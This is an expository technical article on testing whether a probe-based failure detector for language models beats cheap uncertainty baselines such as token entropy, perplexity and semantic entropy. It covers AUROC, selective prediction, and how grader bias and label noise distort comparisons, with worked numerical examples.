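# Testing whether a failure detector for language models beats standard uncertainty measures

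## What a failure detector does and what it has to beat

A failure detector for a language model is any rule that scores each of the model's answers by how likely it is to be wrong. The system around the model can then withhold answers with high scores or pass them to a person. Some detectors do simple arithmetic on probabilities that the model already computes, which takes almost no extra computation. Others are classifiers trained on thousands of graded answers. These need labels, engineering and upkeep, so they ought to find errors that the arithmetic misses.

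Suppose a team has built such a classifier, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.78 on the team's test questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones. A colleague then tries token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (the word fragments in which it writes), and gets 0.75 with a few lines of code. The team cannot tell from these two numbers whether the classifier is worth having, partly because AUROC leaves out much of what the team cares about and partly because "better than entropy" can mean more than one thing.

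### Withholding answers

The model gives one answer to each question, and a grader labels the answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so wrong answers are the positive class. The detector gives each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The team picks a threshold, and the system returns every answer that scores at or below it and withholds the rest. Researchers call this abstention, or selective prediction.

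Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong:

- coverage = answers given / all questions
- selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Coverage and selective risk mean little separately, since a system that answers almost nothing can have a very low selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold: fixing the highest tolerable selective risk and maximising coverage, or fixing the lowest acceptable coverage and minimising selective risk. A deployed system's operating point is the single threshold at which it runs.

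The examples from here on use invented numbers, in which the team has 1,000 test questions and the model gets 300 of them wrong. With no detector, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If the system withholds 200 answers at random, about 240 of the remaining 800 are wrong, so selective risk is still 30%. A perfect detector would withhold 200 wrong answers, leaving 100 errors in 800, or 12.5%. Any useful detector will have a selective risk between 12.5% and 30%, but so will token entropy.

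The idea is much older than language models. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points to 1970 work by Chow and by Hellman. Chow derived how errors trade off against rejections for an optimal recogniser that knows all the class probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these probabilities are rarely known in real problems.

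Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks. They paired a trained classifier with a selection rule that accepts an input when a confidence score clears a threshold. They observed that the score only has to rank the inputs and need not be a true probability. On image classifiers, they compared the largest probability in the network's output with MC-dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The simpler score did about as well as MC-dropout on the two smaller datasets and better on ImageNet. When each accepted 60% of the ImageNet inputs, the error rate on those inputs was 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with MC-dropout.

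Failure detection is more complicated for language models because their answers are free text. Someone has to decide what counts as wrong, and no single output probability represents the whole answer. The same set-up still applies. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for question answering, labelling incorrect answers 1 and accepting an answer only if its risk score is below a threshold. The gains from withholding answers can be modest. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which tests abstention on questions that two models had answered with high confidence, withholding the fifth of answers with the lowest token confidence raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.5% for a Mistral model and from 73.8% to 78.9% for a Qwen model.

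### AUROC by hand

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting half.

As an example of computing an AUROC, suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right answer makes twelve pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the wrong answer scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if the two tie.

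| | right, 0.7 | right, 0.4 | right, 0.3 | right, 0.1 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| wrong, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| wrong, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The total is 9½ out of 12, so the AUROC is 0.79. A value of 1.0 would mean that every wrong answer outscores every right one. A score unrelated to correctness gives about 0.5, and so does a detector that gives every answer the same score, since every pair is then a tie. Values well below 0.5 usually mean that someone has reversed the sign, which is easy to do because many papers score confidence instead of doubt. For instance, Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, defines AUROC as the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. Reversing both the score and the positive class leaves the AUROC unchanged, but reversing only one turns 0.78 into 0.22.

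AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores leaves the AUROC at 0.79, but a threshold of 0.5 then withholds no answers instead of three.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the system gives four of the seven answers and one of those is wrong, so coverage is 57% and selective risk is 25%. Now suppose the model is far better, so that each right answer appears ten times and the three wrong ones stay as they are. The total score is now 95 out of 120 pairs of right and wrong answers, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. At the same threshold, the system gives 31 of 43 answers and one of those is wrong, so selective risk falls to about 3%. But the refusals are much less accurate. Two of the three withheld answers were wrong before, and now only two of the twelve are, so users lose ten right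 answers to avoid two wrong ones.

The running example has 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to ranking 163,800 of them correctly, and 0.75 corresponds to 157,500. The team's detector is ahead by three pairs in every hundred, but the team can't tell from that difference whether those pairs lie near the threshold it will use.

### What a detector can read

The choice of detector depends on what the model exposes. At the least, a user sees text. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities"), which are needed to compute token entropy. Whoever runs the model's weights can also read its hidden activations, the long vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, though *The Origins of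 Stochasticity* (2026) classes token probabilities as white-box. Several leading commercial models return only text. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its page on compatibility with OpenAI's software kit, lists the log-probability field as always empty. A team with access only to text can still sample several answers and count how many agree (self-consistency), or have a second model judge the text. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Pinocchio*, training an external model on responses from seven language models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven.

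When the activations are available, the usual tool is a probe, a small and nearly always linear classifier that takes them as input. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with graded answers and save the activation vector *h* at one layer and one token position for each question. They then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* tends to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. This doesn't change the language model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) treat a probe as a direction in activation space, where the score is how far *h* extends along that direction, and they compute the direction with a formula. Logistic regression is a more common way to fit *w*, and *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses it. Phillips and colleagues fit their probe to the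 activations at the last token before the answer begins, so their system could decline a question without writing anything.

If a probe works, the activations contain information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. It hardly matters for flagging errors, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to repair the answers with the same vector.

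From here on, the team's detector is a linear probe. The team runs an open-weight model, so it can use both the probe and token entropy.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The detector works" can mean that it beats chance, that it beats a baseline, or that it adds information the baseline lacks. Papers switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence.

A detector beats chance if its AUROC is above 0.5, by more than luck explains, on answers that weren't used to build it. The team's probe does so easily, with an AUROC of 0.78 on 1,000 answers. But trivial rules can beat chance too, so a high AUROC on its own is very weak evidence that a detector is useful. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881 at predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, while the number of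 tokens in the prompt alone gives 0.657. The probe still beats that trivial rule by a wide margin, but by 0.22 rather than the 0.38 by which it beats chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A "token-cap rule" separates failed responses from sound ones with an AUROC of 1.0 on Apertus, Llama and Mistral models, but it is useless as a warning because its alarms come more than 3,000 tokens late. Even alarms raised at random score 0.915 on Apertus.

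To claim that a detector beats a baseline, one has to compare the two on the same answers, and the result is only as strong as the baseline. Kirin's experiments show how much the choice of baseline can matter. He tried to predict from the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning whether its eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be correct. On 1,164 questions, a probe scored 0.683, against 0.530 for the log-probabilities of those tokens. He then added six simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the depth of the proof. This raised its score to 0.681 and nearly eliminated the probe's lead. One of the six facts was which option is correct, which a deployed system would not know, so the stronger baseline could not be used as a detector in practice. Its score still makes it likely that much of what the probe had picked up was the difficulty of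 the question.

To test whether a detector adds information, a third score combining the detector with the baseline is compared with the baseline alone. In Kirin's test, the combination reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the strengthened baseline. The test set included only 59 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, and Kirin calls the result unresolved.

Phillips and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Their baseline was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

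| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

On Gemma, the probe does not beat semantic entropy, yet the two combined do better than either alone. Phillips and colleagues use a plot for Qwen to explain how this can happen. Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, have a semantic entropy of exactly zero because every sample meant the same thing. Semantic entropy cannot separate the confidently wrong answers in this group from the right ones, so each pair of one wrong and one right answer is a tie and earns half a point. The probe gives these answers different scores, often higher for the wrong ones, so it tends to break the ties correctly.

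For Llama and Ministral, the combination did worse than semantic entropy alone, but the probe may still contain useful information. An ideal combination can ignore a useless input, but one fitted to a few hundred examples may give too much weight to the wrong input. Here, the combination was also fitted on the same examples used to train the probe, and a probe looks better on its training examples than it really is. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in either direction deserve little weight.

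A detector that beats a baseline, and not just on one lucky sample, also adds to it, because a combination of the two could ignore the baseline and use only the detector. But a detector can add to a baseline without beating it, as Gemma's row suggests. Token entropy takes almost no extra computation, so the team would have no reason to drop it in favor of the probe, and the comparison that matters for the decision is entropy alone against entropy plus probe. The figures 0.78 and 0.75 are not enough for this comparison, which requires both scores for each of the 1,000 answers. The combination will score close to 0.78 if the probe mostly flags errors that entropy already flags, but it could score well above that if the probe catches the confidently wrong answers.

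## Deciding which answers count as wrong

The team used a grading procedure, which researchers call a correctness function, to label 300 answers as wrong. Switching to another grader would leave the probe's scores and the token entropies the same, but it would change both AUROCs and could change which detector has the higher one.

### Common graders and their mistakes

Most tests of failure detectors use short factual questions with reference answers such as a name or a year. The simplest grader, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects a right one if the model adds a word or uses a synonym.

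Word-overlap graders give partial credit. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most papers combine them into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and accept an answer if F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three examples of how this goes wrong:

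| Reference | Model's answer | Really | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | right | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Relief | Elevation | right | 0 | 0 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the reference is a single word, an answer of *n* words that contains it has an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, the grader therefore rejects every right answer longer than five words. It can also accept a wrong short answer, such as "23 episodes", because "episodes" matches the reference. Recall does not depend on the answer's length, but a model can get full recall by listing several guesses.

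Embedding graders turn both texts into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. SentenceBERT uses one vector for each text, while BERTScore compares the texts token by token. These graders can match synonyms, but extra words still tend to lower the similarity, and two short answers that differ only in a number can get a very high similarity score.

A judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. It can handle paraphrases and full sentences, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares seven judges with human labels on 900 answers. The judges checked either whether the reference supports everything in an answer (the support prompt) or whether the answer is factually correct (the correctness prompt).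 A true detail that the reference leaves out fails only the support check. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching to the correctness prompt improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the judge's tendency to reject right answers. Results for two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed that a model's capability alone does not determine how strong this tendency is. Longer answers can include more extra details, so a judge with the support prompt probably rejects long right answers more often than short ones.

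Human graders need instructions too. Suppose an answer gives the right year for a novel but the wrong publisher. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators look facts up and counted an answer as wrong if it had any false detail. Other researchers tell annotators to ignore their own knowledge and check only whether the answer means the same as the reference, so those annotators would usually accept the answer despite the wrong publisher.

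### When the grader and the score share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyse how a grader's mistakes affect the comparison between detectors. In their analysis, the effect depends on whether the mistakes are related to the detector's score among answers that are really right, and among those that are really wrong. If they are unrelated, the mistakes lower the AUROC of every useful detector in the same way. If the mistakes and the score both depend on something else, such as the answer's length, the measured AUROC is too high or too low by an amount that differs between detectors. Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025) made a similar analysis at about the same time in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*.

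Answer length is an obvious candidate because several uncertainty measures depend on it. For example, negative sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, multiplied by -1. Each probability is at most 1, so every extra token tends to shrink the product and raise the uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

In the running example, suppose that half of the 300 wrong answers and half of the 700 right answers are long. A score that is high for long answers and low for short ones is then useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose that the grader mistakenly rejects 210 of the 350 long right answers and labels every other answer correctly.

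| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded wrong | 150 + 210 = 360 | 150 | 510 |
| Graded right | 140 | 350 | 490 |

There are 510 × 490 = 249,900 pairs of one answer graded wrong and one graded right. The length score ranks 360 × 350 = 126,000 of them correctly and ties on 102,900. Each tie counts as half, so the measured AUROC is (126,000 + 51,450) / 249,900 = 0.71.

The same grader also lowers the probe's measured AUROC. Of the 510 answers graded wrong, 300 really are wrong, and the probe ranks these above a right answer 78% of the time. The other 210 are right, and if the probe's scores are unrelated to length among the right answers, it ranks these above another right answer only 50% of the time. Its measured AUROC is then (300 × 0.78 + 210 × 0.5) / 510 = 0.66, five points below that of the useless score.

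Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect in four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA), using four models with about seven billion parameters each. They asked the models for one brief but complete sentence, so the answers were usually longer than the reference answers. They scored the answers with eight uncertainty methods, including perplexity (a per-token average of how improbable the answer was), mean token entropy, semantic entropy and probes. They also included two trivial scores, the number of tokens and of characters. Then they graded the same answers with seven correctness functions, some at several thresholds.

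The methods ranked differently depending on the grader. The two length counts were competitive with the uncertainty methods under most word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the judge models. The relative positions of negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes also changed a lot.

To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also computed the rank correlation between each grader's verdicts and the length of the answers. A negative correlation means the grader tends to reject long answers.

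| Grader | Kappa with the four people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
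| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 | |

The judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their grades were also among the least related to answer length, probably because the judges compare meanings, whereas F1 divides by the number of words in the answer. ROUGE-L recall has no length bias, but it agrees less well with people. Some thresholds from earlier papers gave a kappa of zero because the grader put nearly every answer in the same class. Those thresholds may work better on shorter answers.

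This is good evidence against using overlap graders for sentence-length answers, but weaker evidence that any judge is accurate enough. The prompted judge and the model that wrote the 450 answers both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the human annotators checked answers only against the reference. Santilli and colleagues recommend validating a judge against human labels before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, since its mistakes could then affect both.

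Probes can pick up a grader's bias in training. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on the judge's labels. The ROUGE-L probe's confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0.0 for the other probe. If the team both trains and tests its probe on ROUGE-L labels, the probe will get credit for detecting long answers.

### Random labelling errors

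Now suppose the grader's mistakes are random. It mislabels 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, regardless of their length or score. On average, it labels 15 of the 300 wrong answers as right and 35 of the 700 right answers as wrong. The "wrong" group then has 285 + 35 = 320 answers and the "right" group has 665 + 15 = 680, which makes 217,600 pairs of four kinds:

| What the pair really contains | Number of pairs | Chance that the probe ranks it as labelled |
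|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer and a right one, both labelled correctly | 285 × 665 = 189,525 | 0.78 |
| Two wrong answers | 285 × 15 = 4,275 | 0.5 |
| Two right answers | 35 × 665 = 23,275 | 0.5 |
| A right answer and a wrong one, with the labels swapped | 35 × 15 = 525 | 0.22 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.743. The same calculation for token entropy turns 0.75 into 0.717. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues reduces to a short formula:

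measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong, and *b* is the share of answers labelled right that are right. With *a* = 285/320 = 0.891 and *b* = 665/680 = 0.978, the multiplier is 0.869. Every detector's result moves about 13% of the way towards 0.5, and the probe's lead shrinks from 0.030 to 0.026.

Santilli and colleagues describe the AUROC under such errors as noisy but unbiased, although their formula shows that the errors pull it towards 0.5. On average, the errors preserve the order of the detectors as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1, but they change the scores. With noisy labels, the better detector scores 0.743, lower than the 0.75 that entropy gets with clean labels, so the team can't compare its probe with a baseline figure from a paper that used another grader.

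Random labelling errors distort AUROC more when wrong answers are rare. If the model gets only 40 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same 5% rate of labelling errors mislabels 2 wrong answers and 48 right ones. More than half of the 86 answers labelled wrong are then right, and a true AUROC of 0.78 is measured as 0.62. Noisy labels therefore make the measured AUROC depend on how often the model is wrong, even though the true AUROC does not.

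Noise in the training labels is a separate problem because it can make the detector itself worse. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that label errors that depended on the example significantly harmed detectors, while random errors did not.

### Detectors re-tested with a better grader

Janiak and colleagues tested five existing detectors and one of their own, eRank, on answers from a Llama model and a Mistral model to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They labelled the answers first with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The largest changes were for Mistral on NQ-Open, when the prompt contained no example answers:

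| Score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in the answer beats every detector. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy rises from fourth among the six detectors to first. Eigenscore and eRank, which use the model's internal activations, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with answer length on Mistral. Much of their apparent success therefore probably came from ROUGE-L's tendency to mark long answers wrong. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers here, while the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. This is more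 extreme than the invented grader above.

The paper's headline figure for perplexity, a 45.9% drop in AUROC, is the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower number. As a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. Better grading sometimes raises the scores. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. The gap between the graders tended to narrow when the prompt included five examples of short answers, because the models wrote answers that looked more like the references.

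Answer length still helped somewhat to predict wrong answers under the judge. In the tests with example answers, Mistral's answer length had an AUROC of 0.729 on TriviaQA, against 0.637 for perplexity. Janiak and colleagues treated refusals as wrong, which could help a length score if refusals are wordy, but only 11 of the 3,842 answers in that test were refusals, so longer answers do seem to be wrong more often there. Santilli and colleagues found length least useful under their judges, so how much it helps seems to depend on the models and prompts. Length is easy to compute, and the team should include it in its comparison even after fixing the grader.

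### A grading procedure for the team

The team should decide how to treat refusals before it looks at any AUROC. *CHORD* (2026), which presents another detector, groups refusals with correct answers, while Janiak and colleagues grouped them with wrong ones. Suppose 50 of the team's 300 wrong answers were refusals. A detector that scored every refusal 1 and everything else 0 would have an AUROC of 0.58 if refusals counted as wrong and 0.47 if they counted as right. Neither figure measures how well the detector finds false answers. A refusal already withholds an answer, so it makes more sense to leave refusals out of the AUROC and treat them as unanswered when computing coverage.

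Partial answers also need a rule, such as one name when the question asks for two, or a correct main answer with a false detail. The strict rule of Valjakka and colleagues is appropriate if users will rely on the details, but not if they need only the main fact. The team should include whichever rule it chooses, word for word, in both the judge's prompt and the instructions for human graders.

Next, people should label a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the detectors' scores. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three annotators labelled 200 examples and the judge matched their consensus on 97%. A sample of 200 gives only a rough error rate, since 10 disagreements would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Janiak and colleagues instead chose their 200 answers to highlight conflicts between ROUGE-L and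 the judge, which helps to show which grader is better but not how often either is wrong overall.

Discarding difficult cases also makes a judge look better. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. The original sample had 2,000 answers, but the researchers dropped the 147 that the judge first called wrong and then, on a second look, called factual. If all 147 counted as disagreements, agreement would be 88%. In 83 of the 87 disagreements among the answers they kept, the judge had labelled the answer wrong and people had labelled it right.

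The team should report kappa as well as the raw percentage of agreement. If people and the judge each call 30% of the answers wrong, they would agree on 58% by chance, so 95% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.88. The team should also compare the judge's error rate on long and short answers, and on answers with high and low scores from each detector. A judge that is wrong on 5% of answers overall, but on 12% of long correct answers, has a bias that can change a ranking. Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two language models agreed with each other and disagreed with the dataset's human label on about 9% of examples, and the models' measured accuracy rose after people reviewed the conflicts.

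The team should repeat the comparison with a second grader that is likely to make different mistakes, such as a judge from another model family or ROUGE-L recall. If the probe beats token entropy under both graders, its lead is less likely to be due to the choice of grader, though it could still be due to chance if there are too few wrong answers. If the ranking changes, people should label the answers on which the graders disagree, because those answers caused the change. With 1,000 answers and two reasonably good graders, that might mean reading about a hundred.

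## Computing the standard uncertainty baselines

The team's baseline of 0.75 comes from one measure, mean token entropy. Several other measures need little or no extra computation, and any of them might do better on the same 1,000 questions. Each formula below gives a more doubtful answer a higher score, so some have the opposite sign from the versions in the papers that use them. All logarithms are natural.

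### The probability of the answer

As a model writes an answer, it gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. If the answer has *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, there are two common scores:

- summed score = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L)
- averaged score = summed score / *L*

The summed score is the negative log probability of the whole answer. The averaged score is the log of perplexity, so it ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Both require token probabilities but no extra model calls.

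The summed score tends to rise with the length of the answer. Averaging corrects for that, but it also dilutes real doubt. Suppose the question is "Which city is the capital of Canada?" and the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." has seven tokens:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.4 for "Ottawa", 0.99 for the other six | 0.98 | 0.14 |
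| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.99 for "Ottawa", 0.85 for the other six | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The model is equally unsure of the city in the short answer and the first sentence, but the sentence's six easily predicted tokens reduce the averaged score from 0.92 to 0.14. In the last row, the model is sure of the city and unsure only of the wording, yet both scores are almost the same as in the row above, so neither can distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about phrasing.

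In multiple-choice tests, the model can score every option instead of writing an answer. If option *i* has a log-probability of *s*_i, its share of the probability is exp(*s*_i) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the options. The model's answer is the option with the largest share. Two more baselines follow from these shares:

- maximum-probability score = 1 − largest share
- margin score = 1 − (largest share − second-largest share)

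These scores can rank questions differently. For example, one question might have shares of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and a second might have shares of 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. The maximum-probability score is 0.50 for both. The margin score is higher for the first question (0.98 versus 0.67), but entropy is higher for the second (1.24 versus 0.79) because it counts the spread over all four options.

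Length normalisation also affects the maximum-probability baseline. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It computed the maximum probability from both summed and averaged log-probabilities. Summing gave the higher AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.753 with summing and 0.555 with averaging. That gap is large, although the two versions sometimes choose different options, so their AUROCs do not cover exactly the same answers.

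Part of the reason may be that averaging makes the shares depend on the length of the options. If two ten-token options have log-probabilities of −12 and −15, summing gives the more likely option a share of 95%, while averaging gives it 57%. If the options had the same log-probabilities but only one token each, both methods would give 95%. A team that reports only the averaged version could be comparing its detector with a needlessly weak baseline.

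### Token entropy

The log-probability of an answer uses only the tokens that the model chose. Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens that it could have chosen. At position *t*, where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*,

*H*_t = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Mean token entropy is the average of *H*_t over the answer. It needs no extra model calls, but it needs the probabilities of many possible tokens at every position. An interface that returns only the five most likely tokens gives a truncated value that isn't comparable with one computed over the whole vocabulary. The result also depends on whether the average includes punctuation and stock phrases.

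Like the averaged log-probability, mean token entropy dilutes uncertainty about one word in a long sentence. To address this, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the mean entropy with the largest entropy in the answer and compares the result with a reference distribution. The paper reports that, across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers.

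An even simpler fix is to look at one token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, argue that in short factual answers the first meaningful token often commits the model to a particular name or place. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at the next position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the entropy *H*. The score is

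first-token entropy = *H* / log 100

The normalized entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all 100 are equally likely. Its weakness is that it depends on the prompt. If the model answers in full sentences, the first token is probably "The", and the entropy of that token is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty about the city. Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers and warn that the results may not hold for long ones.

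### Ten sampled answers

Sampling measures ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Suppose the team samples ten answers to the question about Canada:

| Sampled answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 3 | Ottawa |
| It's Ottawa. | 2 | Ottawa |
| Ottawa, Ontario | 1 | Ottawa |
| Toronto | 3 | Toronto |
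| Montreal | 1 | Montreal |

The ten answers fall into three groups by meaning, with six, three and one answers. Self-consistency is the largest group's share of the answers, which is 0.6, so the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the team counted exact strings instead, "Ottawa" and "Toronto" would tie for the largest share at 0.3, and the score would be 0.7.

The entropy over exact strings uses the shares 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1:

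−(0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.50

Semantic entropy applies the same formula to the groups of meaning:

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

The difference of 0.60 comes entirely from the three ways of writing "Ottawa". Only the order of the scores affects AUROC, and adding three more questions shows that the measures can disagree about it:

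| Ten sampled answers | 1 − self-consistency (by meaning) | String entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question about Canada | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Two answers, five times each, always in the same words | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One answer in ten different wordings | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| One answer, always in the same words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

String entropy ranks the question answered in ten different wordings as the most uncertain, although the model gave the same answer every time. Self-consistency puts the question with evenly split answers first, because its largest group of equivalent answers is smaller than those of the other questions. Semantic entropy puts the question about Canada first, because its answers include a third city.

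Semantic entropy also differs from self-consistency in that it measures doubt about the question rather than about a particular answer. The answer that the user sees usually comes from a separate run in which the model picks the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). Gabriel and Wang therefore measure the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer, which would be 0.3 if that answer were "Toronto" and 0.6 if it were "Ottawa". Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases. If the model's greedy answers are often in the minority, the share that agrees with them should be the better detector.

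The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, changes all of these values. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Ottawa" 80% of the time and "Toronto" 20%, each as a single token. At 0.7, the split becomes 88% to 12%, and the chance that all ten samples are "Ottawa" rises from 11% to 27%. Both temperatures are in use, and a paper that doesn't report its temperature is hard to reproduce. The number of samples also matters, because it limits how many values a measure can take. With ten samples, self-consistency has only ten possible values and semantic entropy at most 42, so in a test with 1,000 questions, many pairs of questions will have tied scores.

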